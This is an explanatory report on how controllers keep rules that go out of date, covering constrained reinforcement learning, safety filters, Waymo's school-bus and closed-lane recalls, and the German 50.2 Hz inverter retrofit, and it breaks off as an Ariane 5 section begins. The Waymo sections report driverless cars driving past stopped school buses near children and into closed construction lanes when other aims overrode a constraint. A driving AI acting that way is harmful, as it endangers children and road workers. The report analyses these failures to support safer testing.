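# Adapting learned controllers to changing rules and hardware

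## How a learned controller holds its rules, and what happens when they change

A controller is the part of a machine or process that reads sensor data and chooses the next action. A wall thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Engineers traditionally write controllers by hand, using equations that describe the equipment. A learned controller is produced by training instead, which is attractive when nobody has good enough equations. Researchers have trained controllers for robots, drones and cars. Both kinds of controller work under constraints, which are conditions they must respect no matter what they would gain by breaking them, such as a speed limit, a maximum temperature or a voltage band. Some constraints come from the law and others from the equipment, and both the law and the equipment can change over a machine's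 years of service. The controller's software stays the same when a legislature lowers a limit or a brake pad wears thin.

### How training produces a policy

The core of a learned controller is its policy, the function that maps the observed state to an action. The policy is usually a neural network, whose many numerical weights determine which action it returns. For a small driverless shuttle, the state includes its speed, its position and the gap to the nearest obstacle, and the actions are degrees of braking and acceleration. Reinforcement learning starts with arbitrary weights and runs the policy, normally in a simulator. After every step, a reward function written by the designers returns a number, such as one point for each metre of route covered. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions leading to high total reward become more likely, and repeats the cycle, often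 for millions of steps.

The textbook model of this process is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. A policy π earns the score

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where r is the reward at step t, the symbol E stands for an average over many runs, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

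A shuttle trained on J alone would speed whenever speeding covered more metres. The constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman introduced in 1999, adds a cost function c that marks unwanted behaviour, for instance one unit for every second above the speed limit. Training then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

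The number d is the cost threshold, the largest expected total cost a policy may incur.

The constraint limits only the expected total, so individual trips can still exceed d. Ignoring the discount, if d is one second of speeding per trip, a policy with 99 clean trips and one with 100 seconds of speeding passes, because the average is exactly one second. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process with a maximum temperature, where the formulation gives only statistical safety and individual violations remain possible. Occasional violations are tolerable for some constraints, but a robot arm that exceeds its torque limit once may damage itself permanently. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) list torque among the constraints that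 must hold at every step. They note that such constraints are hard to learn and that designers often enforce them with a mechanism outside the policy.

### Four places for a rule

Suppose the shuttle entered service under a legal speed limit of 15 m/s (54 km/h). That number can be in any of four places, and how much work it takes to change depends on which one.

The rule may be stored only implicitly, in the policy's weights. The usual training method turns the constraint into a penalty. The algorithm maximises r − λc instead of r, where λ is a multiplier that Kushwaha and colleagues describe as the price of a violation. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost exceeds d and lowers it when the average cost is below d. The trained policy stays below 15 m/s because speeding was penalised during training, but no single weight contains the number 15, so the limit can't be edited directly.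 Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, point out that the standard model treats costs as fixed, so a new constraint means retraining from scratch even when the task stays the same.

Their own method reduces this problem. One network learns which situations tend to follow from each action, and a separate, small set of weights assigns a cost to those situations. After a rule change, only those weights need refitting. In a two-dimensional maze, the method adapted to a new layout of costs within a few interactions, though the paper acknowledges that the maze is much simpler than the problems in modern reinforcement learning. Separating the two parts helps when a rule is amended, but it should help much less when brakes wear, because the network's predictions of what follows from an action become inaccurate.

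A rule can also be held in a numerical threshold that the policy takes as input while it runs. In the ordinary constrained model, the threshold d is used only during training, and its effect is then fixed in the weights. Girstl and colleagues describe a variant, the budgeted Markov decision process, that lets an operator change the threshold without retraining. The operator still can't change the cost function c. If c counts seconds above 15 m/s, a new threshold can cut the permitted average from five seconds to one, but the shuttle's time at 14 m/s still won't count, because the 15 m/s limit is part of c.

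The third place is a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would lead to a violation. A shield is a safety filter that software builds automatically from a specification in formal logic. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical filter into a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and an intervention rule that decides when the fallback takes over. In most filters, the intervention rule switches from the policy's action to the fallback's when the margin falls below a minimum. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) shows that engineers can design the filter without knowing the task and the policy without knowing the safety rule. This makes the filter an obvious place for a limit that may change, because an engineer can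 edit it without changing the policy.

The policy does not improve as a result. If its weights still lead it to choose 15 m/s and the filter now stops at 10 m/s, the filter will override it repeatedly. Hsu and colleagues warn that a policy that keeps pushing against the edge of the permitted region can produce chattering, erratic motion. Further training with the filter on may not fix this quickly. Cao and colleagues explain that whenever the fallback takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the policy gets little signal about how to avoid the next intervention.

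Finally, the limit may be an entry in a data file, such as a speed map or a settings table, that the controller consults as it runs. Changing the limit then means editing the entry and delivering the file, and delivery can fail. Since 2011, the Cambrian Coast line in Wales has used a conventional signalling system, with no learned components, that sends speed restrictions to trains as data. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, records that four trains ran on the morning of 20 October 2017 while the system was not sending them temporary speed restrictions. One train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where a limit of 30 km/h was in force to give people on the crossing enough warning, but no accident resulted.

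### The same rule with worn brakes

In this example, the shuttle travels at 15 m/s with sensors that cover the 20 m ahead. It cannot swerve, and for simplicity its brakes act at once. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops in v²/(2a). With brakes that deliver 8 m/s², the shuttle needs 225/16, or 14.1 m, so it can stop in time for anything that appears 20 m away. After some years the brakes deliver only 5 m/s². The shuttle now needs 22.5 m to stop, so it reaches an obstacle 20 m away at 5 m/s. The highest speed from which it can stop within 20 m has fallen from 17.9 to 14.1 m/s.

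The shuttle's rule, "do not hit anything", is the same before and after its brakes wear. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from control theory. The failure set is the set of states in which failure has already happened, which for the shuttle means touching an obstacle. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which for the shuttle means that the gap is shorter than its stopping distance, v²/(2a). At 15 m/s with a gap of 20 m, the shuttle is outside the tube with good brakes but inside it with worn ones. The failure set depends only on where the obstacles are, but the tube also depends on what the hardware can do. Only states outside the tube are safe, so the safe region can shrink even when the rule stays the same.

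A safety filter has the same problem, because it too contains a model of the hardware. Hsu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a kind of filter the shuttle might carry, one that rejects any action after which the robot could no longer brake to a stop inside the space it knows to be free. The proof assumes that the robot's dynamics are known. A filter that assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s² still computes a stopping distance of 14.1 m from 15 m/s, so it allows that speed with 20 m of free space, even though the brakes now need 22.5 m. The proof is still correct, but its assumption no longer holds, and a guarantee of this sort applies only under the operating conditions that its designers stated.

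Designers can widen those conditions in advance. Hsu and colleagues count motor wear among the disturbances that a robust filter may allow for, and a filter that assumes braking of 5 m/s² from the first day would set a safe speed limit throughout this example. However, it would hold a new shuttle to 14.1 m/s when 17.9 m/s was safe, and its limit would become unsafe if the brakes dropped to 4 m/s².

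### The same brakes under a new rule

Suppose the brakes stay worn and the authorities lower the legal limit to 10 m/s (36 km/h). At that speed the shuttle stops in 10 m, half its sensor range, and even at 12 or 13 m/s it could stop within that range. This time the failure set grows, because it now includes every state on that road with a speed above 10 m/s. The tube grows too, by an amount that again depends on the brakes. A shuttle approaching the new zone at 15 m/s must start slowing 7.8 m before it on good brakes and 12.5 m before it on worn ones.

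The two changes differ mainly in the evidence they give the controller. Worn brakes show up in the shuttle's own measurements, because the controller commands 8 m/s² of braking and the wheels slow at 5 m/s². *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) uses this kind of mismatch in a learned controller. A network estimates the health of each of a robot's joints from recent observations and actions, on a scale where 1 means fully working, and passes the estimate to the policy as an extra input. The shuttle's brakes would score 5/8, or about 0.63. The designers can train the estimator in simulation, where they know the true health, but the policy has only the estimate on the real robot. For road vehicles, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*,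 predict whether a car with degraded or failed actuators can still follow its planned path closely enough, and suggest using the prediction to restrict the car's actions. They also want the statistical guarantee to hold separately for different conditions, since a predictor can be accurate on average but poor when something has broken.

Detectable is not the same as detected, of course. A shuttle that brakes gently all year collects little evidence about its hardest stop.

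The new speed limit leaves no such mismatch. When it takes effect at midnight, the wheels, the brakes and the camera images are the same as they were a minute earlier. A camera may read a new road sign, or other traffic may slow down, but in general someone has to supply the new rule. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, observes that a breach of law may not be obvious in the way a physical breach is, and adds that legal norms shift with court precedent, so a rule's meaning can change without any change to its text. Research on adaptation often doesn't address the problem of detecting a change. For example, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, assume that the learning system is told when its task has changed, so their experiments test only adaptation.

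### Stale constraints

A stale constraint is one that a controller still enforces in its old form after the rule or the equipment behind it has changed. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, traces the problem to an assumption in most existing methods that constraints fixed at design time remain valid after deployment. A stale constraint can be too loose or too strict. If the limit drops from 15 m/s to 10 and the shuttle still holds to 15, it breaks the law. If the shuttle is updated to 10 but not updated again when the limit returns to 15, it drives more slowly than it needs to. The second error may last longer because nobody gets hurt.

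A stale constraint goes unnoticed because the usual checks compare the controller's behaviour with its own copy of the rule. The shuttle's log lists every second above 15 m/s. It is empty, the reward is as high as ever and no component has failed. An alarm would require a comparison with something outside the controller, such as the current legal text or a measured braking distance. Even a display meant to show staff which rules are in force can mislead them if it draws on the wrong source. On the Cambrian line, the restrictions failed to upload during an automated restart the evening before, and Network Rail's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* notes that a screen still showed them as loaded for transmission to trains.

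### Possible responses

Once someone knows that a constraint is out of date, the quickest response is to stop the machine or restrict what it does, for example by parking the shuttle or keeping it to walking pace. This can be done without knowing the new rule, but it means losing most or all of the service.

If the designers left a parameter adjustable, operators can change it, for example from 15 to 10 in the speed map or from 8 to 5 in the filter. When the hardware or the failure set has changed, engineers may have to recompute the safe region. This takes one line of arithmetic for the shuttle but a heavy calculation for most robots. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for the exact grid-based method at six continuous state variables. If no one has written down the new constraint, software can try to infer it from the behaviour of people or machines that already comply with it.

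Retraining is the most general remedy but usually the slowest. Its risks include catastrophic forgetting, in which a learned system loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. New weights also need checking before anyone relies on them. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that releasing an updated policy does not by itself activate it on any robot. The shuttle keeps using the old policy until someone installs the new one.

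## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

In November 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, updated the software on about 3,000 driverless cars in less than two weeks. The update was meant to stop the cars from driving past school buses that had stopped for children, which some had been doing. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began to examine whether the update had worked. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has pointed to any change in the law during this time, so the case is weak evidence on how a controller could learn a new rule. It is better evidence on how a controller can stop obeying an existing rule, and on how hard it is to show that an update has fixed the problem.

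### The defect and the recall

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the driver's side while children get on or off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a driverless Waymo car approached such a bus from a side street in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, stopped, and then drove around the front of it. The car passed close to children who were getting off, then went down the other side of the bus, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October. The agency had only one incident on file, but it judged that there had very likely been others because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

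On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), she asked whether Waymo had a software fix and whether it would file a recall. The district's lawyer had demanded on 20 November that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The lawyer argued that the software updates were clearly not working, because five violations had followed a letter from Waymo dated 5 November. That conclusion was premature, because the rollout ran from 5 to 17 November and some of those five cars may still have had the old software.

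Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service. It believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and does not require cars to return to a garage. Waymo filed the notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the filing did not change how they drove.

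According to Waymo, cars "stopped or stopping for a school bus" would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The problem came from a separate feature, designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had been in place for some time without causing the problem. Then a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and it moved the car on. The November update stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the bus's way over staying stopped.

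The fault appeared even though the traffic law hadn't changed and, by Waymo's account, the feature that misfired was old. A change to the predictions was enough to change which of two rules took priority. Waymo doesn't specify in the filing which of these parts it trained and which it wrote by hand, so the fault may not come from learning itself. But any controller that weighs several constraints could have the same fault.

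Waymo's field monitoring picked up what the company calls the first known event, also on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Its engineers traced the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. By the time the rollout ended, Waymo had received 12 citations that it links to the defect, the first on 25 September and the last on 14 November. It knows of no collisions.

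### What the law requires

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading. In Austin, the relevant statute is section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) summarises it as a duty to stop, or remain stopped, while the bus displays its signals. The defect described in Waymo's filing concerns the duty to remain stopped, so a test that checked only whether the car braked for the bus would have missed it.

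State school bus laws differ mainly in who has to stop on a wide road. East Oltorf Street in Austin has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane between them. Texas requires oncoming traffic to stop for the bus on such a street, because it exempts oncoming drivers only where a barrier or some other real separation divides the two sides. Section 22454 of California's Vehicle Code exempts oncoming drivers on any road with at least two lanes each way, so the same car could lawfully keep going there. Georgia exempted oncoming drivers across a centre turning lane in 2018 and withdrew the exemption in 2019. A fleet with one setting for the whole country would be too strict in some places or too loose in others, and the right setting can change from one year to the next. Some researchers derive such settings from the text of traffic codes. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses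 varies by location.

### Remote assistance

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update was complete, a Waymo car passed a school bus on East Oltorf Street. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car was coming towards the bus and was the first vehicle to stop for it. It then sent a prompt to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms.

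The November update could not have prevented this violation of the same law, because it only changed how the software ranks two aims. This car had stopped correctly and moved only after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. One possible safeguard would be to keep the car stopped whenever its sensors still detect some sign of flashing lights, whatever the agent replies, although that would sometimes leave a car stuck behind a parked bus. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo what criteria the software and the remote agents use to decide that a car may proceed.

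Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger cars, passed the same bus during that stop. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had also looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. Comparing the robotaxis with human drivers is a fair way to judge how much danger the robotaxis add, but it doesn't show whether the update worked.

### The recall query

School Transportation News reported that the Austin district's count had reached 24 by mid-January and that the district had again asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were travelling. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query (RQ26006) on 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's opening document, which refers to "a large number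 of reported incidents" and dates "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025. NHTSA treats the total as confidential and gives only one figure, eight traffic citations from the Austin district.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer the agency's questions. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo also said it favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that a company can keep updating.

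NHTSA can open a query without having found that the remedy failed, although the query can lead it to demand a new or wider recall. A majority of the incidents could have come after the update even if it reduced their frequency, because that period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while there were roughly 36 weeks of school between the end of the rollout and the opening of the query. If the update had halved the weekly number of incidents in a fleet of constant size, two thirds of all incidents would still have come after it.

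Waymo's reply makes the picture less favourable. If the incidents did stop in March, the later period shrinks to about 13 weeks of school, and most of the incidents could fall within it only if the weekly number had dropped by less than a third. But incidents may have continued without citations, because a citation requires a camera or a witness, and an authority that follows it up. The first event in Waymo's own filing led to no citation.

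The public counts don't match NHTSA's either. Of the 24 violations that Austin had recorded by mid-January, 19 were already on its list in November. NHTSA is presumably counting incidents from later months, from other cities or from Waymo's own records. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions six violations in Atlanta, too few to explain the difference. NHTSA's definition of a violation is also broader than the defect. Its information request included any car that passes a bus whose stop arm is only beginning to extend, whether or not the car slowed down first. Some of the later incidents may therefore have causes that the update wasn't designed to remove, as on East Oltorf Street, and this affects what the engineers have to fix next.

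### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also had trouble with closed freeway lanes, which led to two recalls in 2026. Unlike the school bus rule, which is the same all year and is signalled by the bus itself, a lane closure applies to one stretch of road for a few hours or weeks. The car's map may show the lane as open, so the controller has to recognise the closure from signs and cones or receive it as data.

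NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed by Waymo, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Road authorities had planned these closures, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how well the cars recognized closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

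According to the filing, the cars in the Bay Area events failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause resembles the school-bus defect, because in both cases a reasonable aim overrode a constraint that should have come first. The remedy was broader than the one for school buses. Waymo improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority, made cars slow down when they detect they may be in one, and changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

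The remedy was not enough. CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or an injury. One car also tried to pass a rolling police roadblock on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then suspended freeway trips throughout the country. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* reports that Waymo recalled its cars on 20 November. This second recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. On 30 November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

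Waymo was thus willing to restrict its service on freeways three times in one year but not around school buses. One likely reason is that avoiding freeways disrupts the service less. A taxi that avoids them can still make most city trips, only more slowly. Austin's school district wanted robotaxis off the roads for a total of more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours.

### What would show that an update works

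Waymo says in the school-bus filing that it deployed the update after "successful validation", but does not describe the tests. A convincing test would start by running recordings of the encounters in which cars drove on through both the old and the new software. If the old software does not fail, the test has not reproduced the fault. The recorded bus cannot respond when the new software behaves differently, so the later stages need a simulator in which other vehicles react, and then a real bus on a closed road.

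The test encounters should also vary in ways that matter to the law and to this defect. The car should meet the bus from behind, head-on and from a side street, on both narrow and wide roads, and the bus should sometimes wait long enough for the software to calculate that the car is in the bus's way. The tests should also include remote assistance, with some deliberately wrong answers. Engineers would need to check for the opposite error too, such as a car that now refuses to make way for an ambulance. They should rerun the whole set before every later release, whatever that release is meant to change. The August release altered predictions, and a team that tested only predictions would have had no reason to include school buses.

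Even if a car completes n independent encounters without a violation, the usual statistical bound gives 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 encounters without a violation, and they have to resemble what the cars will meet on the road.

Once an update is released, the most important figure is the number of stopped school buses the cars encounter. Austin's list grew by five incidents after November, compared with 19 before. If the cars met as many stopped buses in the second period as in the first, that would be strong evidence of improvement, since chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about three times in a thousand. If they met a quarter as many, an unchanged failure rate would predict 19/4, or about five incidents, so the update would have made no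 visible difference. The second period was shorter and included the Christmas holidays, so the actual number of encounters was probably between these two cases. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters, the software version in each incident and the time of any request for remote assistance. With these figures, anyone could calculate a failure rate for each version and separate wrong answers from wrong rankings.

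The count must be independent of the software under test. A car that fails to recognise a school bus will record neither a violation nor an encounter, so its failure rate will look lower than it is. The bus on East Oltorf Street had cameras for catching drivers who ignore the stop arm. Where districts have such footage, it can provide an independent count.

Comparing the two versions directly on the road would be even more rigorous, but incidents are too rare for a short trial. Waymo received 12 citations over seven weeks, fewer than two a week for the whole fleet, and a longer trial would leave cars with a known fault driving near children. The company could instead run the old version in the background on updated cars, recording what it would have done but not letting it steer. Whatever the method, Waymo has to keep counting incidents for a long time. The closed-lane incidents listed in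 its second freeway recall began in October, more than three months after its cars had returned to the freeways with the first remedy.

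## German solar inverters and Ariane 5: conventional controllers that kept outdated rules

Engineers wrote the control rules for German solar inverters and the Ariane 5 rocket by hand, so neither is an example of a learned controller. This report includes them because official documents describe them in far more detail than Waymo has given about its software, down to a single frequency setting and a single number conversion. Both cases show how a constraint became outdated, why ordinary operation gave no warning, and how much work it took to replace.

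### Grid frequency and the 50.2 Hz rule

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current of the grid. It also contains a small controller that switches its connection to the grid on and off. In continental Europe the current goes through 50 cycles a second (50 Hz), and large generators across the continent turn in step with it. When power stations feed in more power than customers use, the generators speed up and the frequency rises, and when they feed in less, it falls. Any device connected to the grid can therefore check whether supply matches demand by measuring the frequency.

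Grid operators try to keep the frequency within 0.2 Hz of its 50 Hz target, using a fast reserve of power stations that raise or lower their output automatically. In a 2018 study for the German economics ministry, *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, Döring, Beier and colleagues model this reserve as fully used once the frequency is 0.2 Hz off target. At 50.2 Hz there is too much generation, and the reserve can't reduce it further.

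Until 2011, generators on Germany's low-voltage network had to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz, according to FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a summary from the body that writes the country's technical grid rules. The rule makes sense for a single small plant because disconnecting removes a little of the surplus power. It also helps stop a solar plant from keeping a local stretch of cable live after engineers have cut that stretch off from the main grid.

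The effect of the rule depends on how many plants follow it. Suppose a fault leaves the grid with 3 GW too much generation, enough to use up the reserve and hold the frequency near 50.2 Hz. If the solar plants that switch off were producing 0.3 GW, the surplus shrinks to 2.7 GW and the rule has helped. If they were producing 9 GW, the surplus becomes a shortage of 6 GW. These figures are realistic. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), puts the German solar capacity that could have shut down abruptly at around 9 GW, equal to 9 to 13 large power stations, and the most that Europe's reserve can counter at 3 GW.

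A shortage on that scale would have triggered other cut-offs. Döring and colleagues simulated a fault that pushes the frequency up to 50.2 Hz during strong sunshine and low demand. Plants producing almost 6 GW disconnect at once, and the frequency drops below 49.8 Hz, which is low enough to make more plants disconnect. Twelve seconds after the original fault, the frequency falls past 49.5 Hz. By then automatic disconnection affects nearly 17 GW, and only cutting off whole areas of customers can stop the fall. The researchers chose this combination deliberately, and in their hourly data for 2015, high output from the plants concerned never coincided with low demand.

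No inverter could have detected the problem, because it lay in the number of other plants with the same setting. Each inverter measured the frequency correctly and would have disconnected as the rule required. The number of plants had grown quickly because, as DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* explains, the Renewable Energy Sources Act gave strong incentives to build them. The rule was safe only while their combined output was small compared with the reserve. That condition wasn't part of the 50.2 Hz setting, and everyday operation didn't reveal it because the frequency seldom strays that far from 50 Hz. Engineers found the danger by calculation before it caused a blackout.

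### Replacing the rule in hundreds of thousands of plants

The replacement rule calls for a gradual response. Above 50.2 Hz, a plant reduces its output in proportion to the excess frequency. With the slope that Döring and colleagues assume for plants that comply, the share of output it gives up at frequency f is

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P}=\frac{f-50.2}{0.05\times 50}=0.4\,(f-50.2),$$

or 40% per hertz. At 50.3 Hz, solar plants producing 9 GW would give up 0.36 GW instead of all 9.

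New plants already followed such a rule in 2011. The German government (Bundesregierung) set the requirements for old ones in its *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), an ordinance on the stability of the electricity system. Much of it deals with inverters too old to follow the new rule. A low-voltage plant had to adopt the new curve if its inverter could follow it. If that would have meant buying a new inverter, the 2008 version of the curve was enough. If the inverter couldn't follow that either, a technician had to set a new fixed cut-off at one of 16 values between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz. If this was also impossible, the plant could stay as it was.

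The ordinance required the fixed shutoff frequencies to be spread evenly over the affected capacity in each control zone, the area that one transmission operator keeps in balance. If all 9 GW had needed fixed values, each step would have switched off about 0.56 GW, less than a fifth of the reserve. Because only the distribution over the whole fleet matters, and not whether a single inverter uses 50.45 Hz or 50.55 Hz, a plant's owner could not have worked out the right setting alone. The transmission operators had to supply the values.

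FNN counted about 315,000 low-voltage plants in need of a retrofit and estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per plant. Technicians would have to visit most of them, because remote maintenance was often possible only for plants well above 100 kW. FNN expected the work to take about three years, at 8,500 to 11,000 plants a month. The standby generators that network operators use to supply a neighbourhood during maintenance also needed changes, costing up to €2 million more. These generators had presumably depended on the old cut-off to keep solar plants from interfering.

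The programme grew larger than that, to about 500,000 plants totalling 14.5 GW according to Döring and colleagues, partly because the ordinance also covered plants on medium-voltage lines. The deadlines were 31 August 2013 for plants above 100 kW, 31 May 2014 for those above 30 kW and 31 December 2014 for those above 10 kW. Smaller rooftop systems were exempt. Network operators could recover half of their extra costs through network charges, and a bill before the Bundestag, the federal parliament, provided for spreading half the cost through the levy that paid for renewable energy. Electricity customers therefore paid most of the cost, rather than the plants' owners.

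The middle group, about 90,000 plants, was late. pv magazine (2014) reports that this was because network operators, plant owners, installers and inverter manufacturers all had to take part.

The 50.2 Hz retrofit was complete by the end of 2018, but its exact result was uncertain because nobody had valid information about the settings of some plants. Döring and colleagues estimated that low-voltage plants producing between 2.65 and 3.35 GW could still disconnect at a critical frequency, compared with a European target of 3.16 GW for Germany. They considered the remaining danger small because, in their simulations of a whole year, the sudden loss of a 2 GW export line pushed the frequency past the old threshold only at night, when solar plants produce nothing. They still recommended regular spot checks of plants' actual settings, including those of retrofitted plants.

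BSW-Solar (2025), the German solar industry's association, rejects claims that solar plants would still shut down in large numbers above 50.2 Hz. *Langfristanalysen gemäß §34(1) Kohleverstromungsbeendigungsgesetz*, a long-term study on the grid operators' website, still lists older plants that respond wrongly to frequency deviations among the risks. Both can be right, because there can be too few of these plants left to cause a mass shutdown but enough to make a severe disturbance worse.

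The investigation exposed a second outdated setting. According to BMWi, wind, biomass, hydroelectric and combined heat and power plants with a total capacity of 27 GW would disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, when the grid was already short of power. The government amended the ordinance to cover about 21,000 of these facilities.

Döring and colleagues found that only Germany and Italy had carried out retrofit programmes by 2018. Grid operators in France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to let the old inverters reach the end of their lives. Manufacturers expect an inverter to last 10 to 20 years. An outdated rule eventually disappears with the hardware that contains it, but the risk remains until then. To cover it, European grid operators planned 750 MW of additional reserve from the countries that had not retrofitted.

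### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Grid rules also govern voltage, and old voltage rules contributed to a blackout on 28 April 2025. The power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. It was the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of disconnections caused by excessive voltage.

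Part of the explanation is reactive power, which flows back and forth between the lines and connected equipment without doing useful work. A plant that absorbs more of it lowers the local voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary of the official European investigation, explains that renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, which kept their reactive power proportional to their output. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units while producing 100 will absorb only 10 when its output falls to 50, even if the voltage is already too high. These plants could not counteract a rise in voltage, and they could cause one by changing output quickly.

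Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, plants producing about 2,000 MW disconnected in southern and western Spain. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and more plants disconnected. Automatic defence plans then cut off customers, which is the standard response to a shortage of generation but cannot correct excessive voltage.

Conventional power stations did not provide effective voltage control either. Spanish rules required them to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time, but did not specify how they should respond to rapid changes, and stations that missed the target faced no financial consequence. The operating procedure behind these requirements, P.O. 7.4, dates from 2000, when Spain had hardly any solar power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* concludes that regulatory frameworks need to adapt as the power system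 evolves, though ENTSO-E's summary doesn't name the age of the rules as a cause.

The blackout is a less clear example than the 50.2 Hz rule because the panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations in the grid and equipment that staff had to switch by hand. Some power stations also did not follow the rules that applied to them, and updating the rules would not fix that by itself.

The investigators recommend replacing fixed power factors with active voltage control, pv magazine reports. Spain has begun to do so. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the Spanish grid operator had enabled voltage control at 15 GW of the 32.5 GW of renewable plants that could provide it, including 5 GW in the previous three months.

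### Ariane 5: a number that no longer fitted

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traces the accident to software that had no purpose on this rocket.

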